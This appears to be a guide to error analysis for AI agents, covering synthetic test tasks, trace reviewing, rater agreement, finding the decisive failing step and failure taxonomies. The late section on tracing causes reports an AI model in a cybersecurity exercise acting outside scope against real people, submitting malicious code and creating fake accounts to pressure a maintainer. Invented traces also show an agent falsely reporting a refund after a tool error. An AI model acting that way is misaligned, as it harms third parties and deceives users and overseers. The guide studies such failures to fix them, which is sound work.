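A new agent has no customers, and even a busy one may rarely encounter a situation that worries its developers. In either case, developers can invent requests, called synthetic tasks, and run them through the real agent. A language model asked for test requests without further instructions tends to produce bland, repetitive ones, so the hamel.dev guide recommends choosing a few dimensions along which real requests differ, based on guesses about where the agent may fail.

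For the invented refund agent, the dimensions could be the reason for the refund (broken, wrong item or unwanted), the orders on the account (one match, two similar orders or none) and the customer's manner (clear, terse or angry). Three values for each dimension make 27 combinations. A terse customer with a broken kettle and two similar orders might write, "kettle came smashed, money back pls".

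Husain and Shankar suggest writing about 20 combinations by hand, then having a model add more. A separate prompt turns each combination into a message, which helps avoid repetitive wording. Developers can also generate every combination and remove those that make no sense. This covers rare cases. A model that picks the combinations itself tends to choose more realistic ones but miss the rare ones.

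The intended situation also has to occur when the task runs. The kettle message tests the agent's handling of two similar orders only if the test account contains two kettle orders. In *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, Husain describes keeping a test database of listings for this purpose with the property software company Rechat. His sample code stops with an error if a search that should find nothing returns a listing. He advises using the model to generate only the customers' requests and not the expected answers, because those would carry over the model's biases and limitations.

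Synthetic tasks can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is. The shop's 27 combinations would include as many requests from customers with two similar orders as from customers with one, although few real customers may have two. Models also tend to miss the quirks of specialized documents such as medical records, and they write unrealistic requests in languages for which they had little training data. Husain and Shankar recommend comparing the synthetic requests with real ones as soon as the agent has users.

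### Writing the first notes

In open coding, the reviewer first decides whether the run passed or failed. Husain and Shankar prefer this to a score from 1 to 5, because reviewers interpret the difference between a 3 and a 4 differently and often choose the middle to avoid a decision. A pass/fail judgment loses some detail, but the reviewer can add it in the written note.

If the run failed, the reviewer then describes the first failure in plain words. One early mistake can cause several later ones, and listing them all would make a single problem look like many. With practice, reviewers can also note other failures in the same run if they are clearly independent of the first.

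The note should describe the problem before anyone guesses at its cause. In the earlier invented trace, the payment service refused to refund a broken kettle, and the agent told the customer that the money was on its way to her card. Three reviewers might write these notes:

| Invented note on the kettle trace | Use to a developer |
|---|---|
| "Bad answer. Hallucination." | Very little. A developer would have to read the trace again to learn which statement was false. |
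| "Payment tool is broken. Add a retry." | Misleading. The payment had not settled, so an immediate retry would also have failed. The note leaves out the false message to the customer. |
| "Fail. At the refund step, the payment service replied 'payment not settled, retry after 24 hours'. The agent told the customer it had refunded £42.00. No refund in the database at 10:30." | A developer can check whether the error text reached the model, and can recognize the same problem in other runs. |

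The last note takes perhaps a minute longer to write. It doesn't state a cause, since the reviewer may not be able to identify one from the trace. Husain and Shankar find that reviewers write better notes and have time to read more runs when they put off looking for causes.

In Langfuse's phone support example, a chatbot twice told a user that it couldn't look up printer manuals, although its instructions allowed web searches. It agreed to look them up when the user pushed back again, which suggests that the problem was in how it decided whether to search. A hasty reviewer might have written that the search tool was broken.

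Reviewers should also record problems that aren't the model's fault. For example, an agent with no tool for finding tracking links can tell a customer that an order has shipped but can't provide the link. A developer may later fix this with ordinary code, but the team can't weigh it against other problems unless somebody has written it down.

### When to stop reading

Husain and Shankar recommend starting with about 100 varied traces and reading at least the first 30 without a model's help, because its early suggestions can bias the reader's judgement. After that, a model can look for similar cases while a person accepts or rejects each suggestion. They recommend stopping when new traces no longer reveal new kinds of failure or change the existing ones, a point that qualitative researchers call theoretical saturation. Langfuse recommends stopping after 20 traces without a new category.

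These numbers are based on practitioners' judgement. Husain and Shankar describe their guide as "sharp opinions" that "are not universal truths", and they report no experiment comparing teams that stopped at different points. An agent that does one narrow job may need fewer than 100 runs, and one that handles many kinds of work may need many more.

Saturation is also weak evidence that no new kinds of failure remain. If one run in 20 still contained a new kind, a random sample of 20 runs would include none of them 36% of the time. If only one run in 100 did, the sample would include none 82% of the time. A team that stops at saturation has probably found the common failures, but it may have missed rare, serious ones. Tired readers may also stop noticing new kinds of failure because they have begun to fit everything into the kinds they already know.

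### One reader or several

For most small and medium-sized companies, Husain and Shankar recommend putting one expert, whom they call a "benevolent dictator", in charge of deciding what counts as good work. At the shop, this might be an experienced member of the refunds team. One reader can work quickly and apply one standard, without meetings to settle disagreements. Developers can still help by noticing faulty tool calls that a refunds expert may overlook, and an outsider can spot obvious problems, such as a vague request that the agent never clarified.

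Husain and Shankar are sceptical of having an outside firm read the runs, because its staff may not know what customers expect and won't be improving the agent themselves. They make an exception for hired specialists. For example, AnkiHub, a maker of study software, employed fourth-year medical students to assess its medical answers.

If only one person reads the runs, nobody can see that reader's mistakes. For example, if the refunds expert marks every polite refusal as correct without checking the dates, the count of policy failures will be too low, and nobody will be able to tell from the notes. A company that serves several countries may also need readers who know what customers in each country consider acceptable.

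When two people label the same runs, their raw agreement can look better than it is, because they would sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of runs on which the readers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each kept the same overall pass rate but judged independently. Suppose two readers separately label the 100 invented runs.

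| Invented counts | Reader B: pass | Reader B: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A: pass | 60 | 10 |
| Reader A: fail | 6 | 24 |

The two readers agree on 84 of the 100 runs, so the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is 0.84. Reader A passes 70% and reader B passes 66%, so chance agreement is 0.70 × 0.66 + 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.564. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.564) / (1 − 0.564), or about 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more agreement than expected by chance.

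Kappa also depends on how common failures are. If both readers passed 82 runs, both failed 2, and each failed 8 that the other passed, they would again agree on 84, but chance agreement would rise to 0.82 and kappa would fall to 0.11. Similarly, when Potts and Sudhof had two models sort invisible failures into types, the models agreed on 94% of the labels, but the average kappa across the types was only 0.60. Reporting the full table of verdicts alongside kappa is safer, because it shows whether the readers disagree often or have few failures to agree on.

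Chen and colleagues' three experts disagreed considerably about which runs were useful to a developer. The strictest judged 57% useful and the most generous 74%. For the 130 runs that all three considered useful, they mostly agreed on the main reason. This suggests they differed less about what they saw than about how serious it had to be for a run to count as useful, although the runs all three chose may also have been the easiest to explain.

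The disagreements are often more helpful than the score. If most of the 16 disputes between the readers in the invented example are about runs where the agent gave a correct refund but didn't say when the money would arrive, one written rule could settle those. Husain and Shankar advise readers to label independently before any discussion, add a rule or example for each dispute, and relabel the runs it affects. An expert decides the remaining cases.

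One main reader with occasional checks by a second seems a sensible compromise for a small team. In *CUA-SWE*, a second reviewer labelled 32 of the 214 runs before seeing the first reviewer's labels, and the two then settled their differences.

### Criteria that change during reading

Readers can also disagree with their own earlier verdicts. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports this from a study of EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks for a language model's answers. Nine people with experience building products on language models each had up to 40 minutes to create checks while thinking aloud. In the standard task, a model had to extract up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe them. EvalGen suggested criteria, the participants marked answers good or bad, and the tool chose the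 checks that best matched their marks.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met new kinds of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers they decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. Another participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." This participant had noticed that the model sometimes removed only the hashtag symbol, turning "#Nike" into "Nike", and was no longer sure whether that broke the rule against hashtags.

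People need criteria to judge answers, but judging answers helps them work out their criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Some participants in their study went back and changed earlier marks. Another marked an answer as bad to stay consistent with earlier marks, although it no longer seemed bad.

The study was small and short, all the participants were experienced, and they judged brief answers instead of long agent runs. Shankar and colleagues argue that more time wouldn't settle the criteria, because each new answer can raise a new question, but their sessions were too short to test this. Husain reports a similar case from the software company Honeycomb, where an employee reviewing database queries written by a model realized he had been judging some unusual cases inconsistently. This adds only a little support, because it is a single anecdote and Husain is a consultant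 who teaches with Shankar.

Changes in judgement aren't always improvements. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people assessing chatbot answers grew more familiar with the criteria over the first two rounds but not necessarily more accurate. Some seemed to value length and apparent effort above factual accuracy. Someone reading refund traces could similarly get used to a common failure and start to accept it.

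Drift also distorts the counts. Suppose the reader of the invented refund traces initially passes runs in which the agent doesn't mention when the money will arrive. By run 40, several customers have written back to ask, and the reader decides the omission is a failure. Unless the reader revisits the first 39 runs, the count of this failure will be too low, and the agent may seem to get worse halfway through the sample.

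Judging some of the same items again can reveal such a shift. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), researchers asked people to rate research ideas in two waves and included control ideas in both. They subtracted the change in each person's ratings of the control ideas from that person's later ratings of the AI-generated ones. With pass or fail verdicts, the shop could use a simpler check, in which the reader finishes the sample and then judges ten of the earliest runs again without looking at the first verdicts. If several verdicts change, the reader should write down the new rule and apply it to the whole sample before anyone counts the failures.

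## Finding the step that caused a failure

The shop's reviewer has recorded the first failure in each of the 30 failed runs. If a developer repairs the step where that failure occurred, the run may still fail, because the agent may have recovered from the early error and failed for another reason. To choose a repair, the developer needs to find the step that caused the run to fail.

### Symptom, first failure and decisive step

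The invented trace below adds detail to a run described earlier, in which the refund agent picked the wrong one of two orders. On 1 December a customer writes that her toaster arrived broken. The shop refunds damaged goods within 30 days of delivery.

| Step (invented run) | What the agent did | What came back | Role in the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Called `find_customer` with the login email | Customer C-311 | – |
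| 2 | Called `find_order` with the email in place of the customer number | "Error: invalid customer number" | First failure |
| 3 | Called `find_order` for C-311, "toaster" | Order 6120, delivered 2 October; order 6874, delivered 20 November | – |
| 4 | Chose order 6120 without asking the customer | – | Decisive step |
| 5 | Called `search_policy` with "arrived broken" | Full refund within 30 days | – |
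| 6 | Told the customer that the return period had passed | – | Visible symptom |

The agent corrected its faulty step 2 call at step 3, so fixing that call would save a moment but would not prevent the refusal. The customer sees only the refusal at step 6, which follows correctly from the order the agent had chosen. She would have got her money if the agent had asked at step 4 which toaster she meant.

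Long runs can contain many errors of all these kinds. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) marked every failure in 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which several agents browse the web and handle files. They found 295 failures, almost seven per run.

### The counterfactual definition

Most research on this problem uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They write a run as τ = (*s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, …, *s*_T), where each *s* is a state of the system and each *a* is an action. *Z*(τ) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Now replace the mistaken action at step *t* with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the run continue. Call the new run τ⁽*ᵗ*⁾. The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction turns failure into success:

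*t*\* = min { *t* : *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ⁽*ᵗ*⁾) = 0 }

If several agents share the task, the one that acted at *t*\* is responsible for the failure.

Whether a step counts as decisive depends on how the run continues after that step is corrected. Zhang and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make the harmless step 2 of the toaster run decisive, since a run in which every later action was correct would end in a refund. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead reruns the system from the corrected step, so its other mistakes can still occur. Correcting step 2 then probably changes nothing, because the agent still finds two orders and may still pick the older one. *ReCast*'s method is more useful to a developer, who can fix one thing at a time but can't make every later action correct.

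### Where the definition breaks down

Some failures have more than one sufficient cause. Suppose the payment for order 6874 had not settled, and the payment service would therefore have rejected a refund. Even if the agent had asked which toaster the customer meant, the run would still have failed two steps later. No single correction would make the run succeed, so *t*\* does not exist, and a label that names one step can't describe the problem.

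In other runs, any one of several corrections would have prevented the failure. The agent could have checked at step 5 whether the other toaster qualified, or asked about it before refusing at step 6. By convention, the definition picks the earliest of these, but the best fix may belong at a later step. For example, requiring the agent to look for other matching orders before it refuses a refund would catch wrong choices whatever their cause.

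A reader can also easily blame an error that the agent later overcame. In one case that Barke and colleagues found, Zhang and colleagues' label marks the step where a team of agents had trouble with its web browser. The coordinating agent got around this by switching to a file-reading agent, and the run became unrecoverable only when the coordinating agent later made up a file path. Barke and colleagues therefore look for the first failure from which the agent does not recover. This is easier to judge from a trace, although the same agent might have recovered on another attempt.

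Random variation makes all these judgements less certain. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that the same test can pass once and then fail with no change to the agent. Developers may then be unable to tell whether a real defect, chance or the environment caused a failure. A corrected run that succeeds once might also have succeeded without the correction.

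The remedy is to compare two sets of reruns and treat the effect of a step as a difference in probability:

effect of step *t* = P(success if step *t* is corrected) − P(success if step *t* stays as it was)

Suppose the shop replays the toaster run 20 times with the agent asking the customer at step 4, and 17 replays succeed. In another 20 replays with step 4 unchanged, 4 succeed because the agent notices the second order later. Asking raises the success rate by an estimated 65 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 35 to 80. Step 4 clearly matters, but the team has to decide how large an effect makes a step "decisive".

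### Finding the step by hand

The method that takes the least effort is to work backward from the visible symptom to the earlier step that supplied the information used there, then do the same from that step. The search ends at a step that received correct information and produced something wrong. In the toaster run, the refusal relied on the policy check, which was right for order 6120. The policy check relied on the agent's choice of order. The agent had both orders available when it chose, so the search ends at that choice.

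*SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a longer chain. At step 5, an agent working on a network decides not to inspect a configuration and assumes a parameter is 40. It uses 40 in a calculation at step 12 and gives the user a wrong result at step 20. The user replies that the configuration specifies 42. All three steps are wrong, but only step 5 introduced the error.

Reading upstream works less well when the agent left something out. If the refund agent never checked the policy, the trace contains no policy step, so the reader has to know that one belonged there.

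Another method is to reduce the failure to its simplest test. Suppose a developer suspects that the error message at step 2 led the model to pick the older order. She can set up a test account with two toaster orders, use a version of the tool that accepts email addresses, and send a single short message. If the agent still picks the older order in most of ten attempts, the error message isn't needed to produce the failure. If the agent asks which toaster the customer means, she can restore the removed pieces one at a time until the failure returns.

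Replaying a run from a corrected step directly tests whether the correction would have prevented the failure, provided that the harness saved enough to restore the run. The correction has to be something the agent could have done with the information it had. Changing 6120 to 6874 in the trace would give the agent knowledge that only the customer had. Making the agent ask her is a fair correction, though a person or another model then has to answer in her place. Replaying takes more work than reading the trace, so it makes most sense for failures that are common or expensive, or whose cause the team disputes.

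### The transition failure matrix

These methods explain one run at a time. Husain and Shankar recommend a transition failure matrix for finding patterns across many runs of an agent with several steps. Each row is the last step that succeeded, and each column is the step where the first failure occurred. The matrix below covers the 30 failures of the invented refund agent and counts a correct refusal as a success at the refund step.

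| Last success (invented data) | Failed at find order | Failed at check policy | Failed at issue refund | Failed at report result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify customer | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Find order | – | 12 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| Check policy | – | – | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Issue refund | – | – | – | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 6 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 30 |

The column totals match the earlier count by step, in which four runs failed at the refund. In three of those runs, the agent found the order and paid without checking the policy, so it refunded customers who did not qualify. The reviewer recorded these failures at the refund because the missing check left no step to mark. Only the fourth run, the one with the broken kettle, involved a refusal by the payment service. A developer who had only the totals might spend a week on the payment tool and miss the skipped policy checks.

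Half of the failures, 15 in all, therefore came immediately after the "find order" step. All 15 concern the policy, which the agent misapplied in 12 runs and skipped in three. The count by step had attributed 40% of failures to the policy.

To find out how risky a transition is, the team also has to count the runs that made it safely. Suppose the agent skipped the policy check in five of the 100 runs, and two of those customers qualified for a refund anyway. The refund step then failed in three of those five runs (60%), compared with one of the 77 runs that had passed the check. Five runs are too few for a precise rate, but the difference is large enough to justify making the harness block any refund without a prior policy check.

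The matrix suits agents that move through a few named stages. A coding agent may read, edit and test files in any order, so its developers would first have to group its steps into stages, and different groupings would give different hot spots. The matrix also sorts runs by their first failure, so if an agent often makes an early error and recovers, the column for that error fills up with runs that failed for other reasons.

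### The first tests of automated attribution

Finding the step by hand is slow. Three experts needed about 84 hours, or roughly 27 minutes per failure, to label the 184 failures in Who&When, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues published with their definition. Of these failures, 126 came from agent teams that an algorithm had assembled for a particular question, and 58 came from Magentic-One. The questions required web research and other tool use.

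The experts applied the counterfactual definition by reading the logs, not by rerunning the agents. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled these through discussion. Some of the labels in Who&When are therefore probably wrong, so a perfect method would score below 100%.

Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of using language models to find the responsible agent and the decisive step. A model read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the exact step. On the longer Magentic-One runs, no method found the step more than 9% of the time.

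*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) set a broader task, in which a model had to find all the errors in a trace and identify their types instead of choosing one decisive step. Four annotators with experience in software and log debugging marked 841 errors in 148 traces of agents that answered research questions or repaired code. The best model of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% when both the place and the type had to be right. Many of the errors arose naturally, but Deshpande and colleagues also gave the coding agent extra restrictions, such as limits on output length, to provoke more.

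### Checking rules at each step

A trace often contains evidence of an error that a model misses when it reads everything at once. AgentRx, built by Barke and colleagues, looks for this evidence by writing rules and checking them at each step. It derives the rules from the tools' specifications, any written policy and the run so far. Each rule has a condition for when it applies and a statement that must then be true. In one example, a shopping agent tells a customer that 11 T-shirt options are available, and AgentRx writes a rule that checks this number by counting the options in the tool's reply. For the refund agent, a rule might require a policy check on the same order before any call to `issue_refund`. This would catch the skipped checks that are easy to miss when reading upstream.

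AgentRx checks some rules with ordinary code and others with a language model. It then passes the violations to a judge, another model prompt that names the first failure the agent did not recover from. Barke and colleagues tested it on 170 failed runs that people had labelled. Three annotators agreed closely on a subset of 30 runs (average kappa 0.89). The table shows how often GPT-5 named the exact step when given only the trace, and when also given the violations and a checklist of failure types.

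| Failed runs | Number | Median steps | Trace alone | With violations and checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop service (τ-bench) | 39 | 36 | 30% | 39% |
| Cloud incidents (Flash) | 42 | 3 | 80% | 80% |
| Web and file tasks (Magentic-One) | 44 | 33 | 33% | 36% |
| Two earlier collections, including Who&When | 45 | 10 | 52% | 62% |

These gains are smaller than the headline average improvement of 75%. That figure is a relative improvement over an adapted version of Zhang and colleagues' older method, and it uses the best variant of AgentRx for each collection. The high score on cloud incidents is weak evidence of performance on hard cases, because the median run there has only three steps to choose from.

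The rules can also mislead the judge. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent treated a PDF as downloaded when it was not, and planned its work around the file. AgentRx picked out a violation at step 51, where a safety filter blocked the agent. The violation was real, but it was a later symptom of the earlier mistake.

### Following dependencies backwards

Two other systems automatically trace errors back to earlier steps using a graph of which steps depend on which. In *AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026), the links in the graph represent consecutive actions by the same agent, messages between agents, and data passed from one step to another. The system starts at the visible error, collects the steps that lead to it, and ranks them by a formula based on their position, their number of links and words such as "error". The search and ranking use no language model and take 0.12 seconds per trace.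 On 550 synthetic failures, the system ranked the step that caused the failure first 94.9% of the time, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4 reading the whole trace.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to draw the links between steps, so the graph can record that a later step relied on an earlier conclusion. The model flags suspicious steps, then traces where each error came from and whether later steps spread or corrected it. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, left out the film *Demon Slayer* when it compared two rankings at step 16, and reported five shared films instead of six at step 19. The retrieved table was correct, so DeFA identified step 16 as the cause, matching the human label.

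On all 184 failures in Who&When, DeFA found the exact step 49% to 53% of the time, depending on the model. The best competing method was 8 to 10 percentage points behind with each model. This advantage mostly disappears if an answer within three steps of the correct one counts as correct. By that measure, asking DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the step in a single prompt succeeded 73% of the time, against 69% for DeFA with the same model. A developer who will read the neighbouring steps anyway may gain little from DeFA's graph.

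ReCast feeds the trace to a language model, records the model's internal activity at each step, and uses a small trained network to pick the step that looks most like a decisive error. Jin and colleagues trained it on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs. ReCast beat the strongest competitor on Who&When by about 6 points on the algorithm-built teams and 9 on Magentic-One. But it doesn't explain its choice, so a developer still has to work out what went wrong at that step.

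### Starting from a user's complaint

A complaint can narrow the search because it identifies a particular wrong result. SIRCA, a system built by Jiang and colleagues, finds the steps that produced the disputed result and labels each one, for example as the origin of the error, a step that passed it on, or an error the agent had already corrected. It can also suggest that an action was missing, such as a policy check. A language model then suggests repairs and estimates whether each would resolve the complaint. SIRCA doesn't rerun the agent, so these estimates are untested.

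Jiang and colleagues collected 50 runs from telecommunications work in which a user had objected to something, and labelled one or more causes in each. SIRCA found at least one labelled cause in 47% of the runs. Only about a fifth of the steps it named were labelled causes. That share was slightly higher with simpler prompts, but they named fewer steps and missed more causes. On Who&When, SIRCA averaged 44% for the algorithm-built teams and 27% for Magentic-One across five models. That dataset contains no user complaints, so SIRCA generated substitutes from the information about the failed task, and the scores reflect its graph more than its use of feedback.

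### Searching long runs more than once

The traces in most of these collections are short enough for a model to read in full. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 human-labelled failures with much longer traces. Their median length is 286,000 tokens, more than 100 times that of a typical run from Who&When's algorithm-built teams. Models given these traces tended to choose a plausible cause before examining much of the evidence.

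In Continual Search, a judge with tools for reading the files gives an answer, and three further prompts tell it to challenge that answer and look for evidence it hasn't read. This raised the F1 score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 0.471 to 0.608. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed causes and false ones. Simply asking the model to reconsider raised its score to 0.479. With GPT-5.5, either kind of prompt raised the score from 0.356 to 0.569, so the instruction to search made no difference for that model.

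Raj and colleagues also tested Continual Search on other collections. On TRAIL, it raised GPT-5.5's score from 14% to 21% when both the location and type of an error had to be right, so finding every error remains hard even for much newer models. On a set of 33 research runs, Opus 4.8's score rose from 9% to 15%, or two more correct answers. On short traces, the extra prompts often made results worse, because the judge had already read nearly everything and being pressed to reconsider led it to abandon correct answers. A team would do better to reserve repeated searches for runs too long to read in one pass.

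### Do planted failures and model-written labels inflate the scores?

The 95% for AgentTrace and the roughly 50% for DeFA come from very different tests. Wang generated correct runs, planted a bug in each and extended its effects to later steps, so the right answer was known in advance. He placed 60% of the bugs at step 2 or 3. A version of AgentTrace that used only a step's position still scored 87.3%. Wang argues that early planning errors matter most in real systems too. That may be true, but a method tuned on one pattern of positions could do much worse on an agent that usually fails late.

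Deng and colleagues provide the best comparison because they ran the same methods on Who&When and on 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, a newer collection made by planting errors. The table shows their results for identifying the exact step with the model GLM-5.2.

| Method | Who&When (natural failures, human labels) | Who&When Pro (planted errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log in one prompt | 18% | 70% |
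| One step at a time | 27% | 69% |
| Repeated halving | 32% | 64% |
| AgentRx | 39% | 68% |
| DeFA | 53% | 80% |

Every method did far better on planted errors, and the simplest gained 52 points. Planting is probably not the only reason, since runs in Who&When Pro average just 7.5 steps, some have more than one accepted answer, and the human labels in Who&When contain mistakes. But planting does give each run a known cause, which removes many of the cases in which several errors contribute or no single correction is enough. Even in synthetic runs, 12 of AgentTrace's 28 wrong answers involved more than one plausible cause.

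Labels written by a model could inflate scores in another way, since a judge may make the same mistakes as the labelling model. Suppose a model labels 100 runs and gets 60 right. A similar model, acting as judge, agrees with 50 of the correct labels and 30 of the wrong ones. Its measured accuracy is 80%, but it found the true step in at most 60 runs. The collections above rely mainly on human labels or planted errors, so their scores don't show how large this effect is in practice. When Barke and colleagues ran AgentRx on 1,022 traces that had no suitable human labels, they avoided the problem by describing the pattern of its answers without calculating an accuracy.

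For ordinary failures, the human-labelled results are the better guide. They suggest that a good method identifies the exact step about half the time, and less often in long runs. Automated attribution is therefore useful for deciding where to start reading, but a team that tallied the software's answers without checking them would make many repairs in the wrong place. The team can measure the error rate on its own agent by having someone label about 30 failures before seeing those answers.

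### Testing a cause by changing one fact

Replays can test an explanation without relying on anyone's label. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an investigation that used replays in this way to study Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. Three months earlier, AISI had given the model access to the real internet and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, though no harm resulted.

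A reader tracing a failure back through earlier steps may find a mistaken belief that did not cause it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, studied a model that had often stated in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were simulated. They recreated the evaluation in simulations and also asked the model questions about what the evaluation covered. The model again often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. If the mistaken belief had caused the attacks, the model should have held back in those situations.

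These results suggest that the stated belief isn't the main cause, but they don't rule it out, because a model may judge a situation differently when questioned than while pursuing a task. They still give developers reason to distrust the explanations that models write in their traces. A more direct test is to replay the run with only the suspected cause changed. If the refund agent writes that it skipped the policy check because the customer sounded certain of her rights, the shop can replay the run several times with a hesitant customer. If the agent skips the check just as often, rewriting the prompt to resist confident customers probably won't help.

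## Sorting failures into categories

The shop's reviewer has written a note on each of the 30 failed runs, but the notes are all worded differently, so nobody can count how often each kind of failure occurs. In axial coding, the reviewer groups notes that describe the same behaviour, names and defines each group, then goes back through the runs to label them. The hamel.dev guide calls this the most important step in error analysis.

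### From notes to categories

Here are ten of the 30 invented notes, with the step where each run first failed.

| Note | Step | What the reviewer wrote (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find order | Two toaster orders fit. Agent took the older one without asking. |
| 2 | Find order | Customer wrote "the lamp" and has bought three. Agent took the latest without asking. |
| 3 | Find order | Customer wrote "coffee maker". The shop lists it as "espresso machine", so the search found nothing. Agent told her she had no such order. |
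| 4 | Check policy | Lamp arrived broken 20 days ago. Agent applied the 14-day limit for unwanted goods and refused. |
| 5 | Check policy | Agent had the right 30-day rule but counted from the order date instead of the delivery date, and refused. |
| 6 | Check policy | Customer changed her mind about a rug after 25 days. Agent applied the rule for damaged goods and paid. |
| 7 | Issue refund | No policy search. Agent paid for a fan delivered 50 days ago. |
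| 8 | Issue refund | Payment service refused. Agent told the customer it had refunded £42.00. |
| 9 | Report result | Database shows a refund of £18.50. Agent told the customer £81.50. |
| 10 | Report result | Refund went to the customer's card. Agent told her it was store credit. |

The reviewer gives note 8 its own category. Grouping by step would put it with note 7, but the two have little in common. In note 7 the agent never looked at the policy, while in note 8 it followed the policy and then announced a refund that hadn't happened. Note 8 looks more like notes 9 and 10, because all three customers received a false message. But the customer in note 8 is still waiting for her money, and a developer would find similar runs by looking for a payment error with no refund in the database.

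Notes 4, 5 and 6 start in a group called "wrong policy decision", which holds 12 of the 30 runs. The reviewer splits this group because its failures need different fixes. A few lines of ordinary code can count days correctly, while an agent that picks the wrong rule may need a clearer policy document.

Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, followed similar rules when they built a list of 65 failure types from research papers and reports posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. They merged labels that described the same mechanism, and split failures that looked alike but differed in cause, remedy or the signal that would reveal them. They kept a category only if it helped with diagnosis or engineering in a way the existing ones did not.

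Each category then needs a definition that says what belongs in it and what doesn't.

| Category (invented) | Include if | Exclude if | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked an order without asking | Two or more orders fit the message and the agent chose one | The message identified a single order | 5 |
| Used the wrong policy rule | The agent applied a rule for another kind of return | The rule was right but the agent miscounted the days | 7 |
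| Miscounted the return period | The rule was right but the agent used the wrong date or miscounted | The agent took the time limit from the wrong rule | 5 |
| Paid without checking the policy | The agent issued a refund with no earlier policy search for that order | The agent searched and misread the result | 3 |
| Reported success after a tool error | The payment tool returned an error and the agent told the customer it had paid | The database shows the refund | 1 |
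| Misstated a completed refund | The database shows the refund but the message gets the amount, date or destination wrong | The database shows no refund | 8 |
| Other | No definition above fits | – | 1 |

After writing the definitions, the reviewer labels all 30 runs again from the traces, and one run changes category. The reviewer had filed it under miscounting because its note was only "refused a broken radio after 20 days". The trace shows that the agent counted the 20 days correctly but compared them with the 14-day limit for unwanted goods. The wrong-rule count rises from six to seven, and the miscounting count falls from six to five.

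The reviewer can apply the same definitions to the other 70 runs. "Paid without checking the policy" also fits the two successful runs in which the agent skipped the check.

### What makes a category useful

A category should name something the agent did that a reader can find in the trace. "Bad answer" would fit nearly every failed run, and "hallucination" would cover notes 8, 9 and 10 without distinguishing a missing refund from a mistyped amount. A developer who sees "reported success after a tool error" knows to look for a tool error and then the agent's claim of success.

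A category should also point to something the team can change. One test is whether a single repair would probably fix most of the runs in the category. "Wrong policy decision" fails this test. The repair doesn't have to involve the model. For example, the shop could prevent the failure in note 3 by changing its product search to treat "coffee maker" and "espresso machine" as possible names for the same thing.

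Finally, two people should apply the category in the same way. In a pilot by Li and colleagues, readers' agreement beyond chance (kappa) was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because the boundaries between categories were unclear. In a later check, two people independently labelled the failure type for 150 failures from GitHub and 80 from the literature, with kappas of 0.65 and 0.72 respectively. Clearer boundaries probably helped, though the readers had also had more practice.

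Yes-or-no questions can make the boundary between categories easier to apply, and Barke and colleagues wrote them for each category in AgentRx. When something blocks an agent, for example, one question is whether its plan would have been feasible and correct without the block. If not, the plan was wrong and the block is a poor explanation for the failure. The shop's reviewer could ask, "Is there a policy search for this order before the refund?" Two readers will nearly always agree on the answer, but they might disagree about whether the agent had been careful enough.

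### MAST

The best-known published list of failure categories is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which a team at the University of California, Berkeley introduced in 2025. The team read 150 traces from systems in which several agents share a task. They began with open coding, revised their categories as they read, and ended with 14 failure modes in three groups.

| Group | Failure modes |
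|---|---|
| System design | Disobeys the task specification; disobeys its role; repeats steps; loses conversation history; doesn't recognize when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarts the conversation; doesn't ask for clarification; drifts from the task; withholds information; ignores another agent's input; acts against its own reasoning |
| Task verification | Stops too early; checks the result incompletely or not at all; checks it incorrectly |

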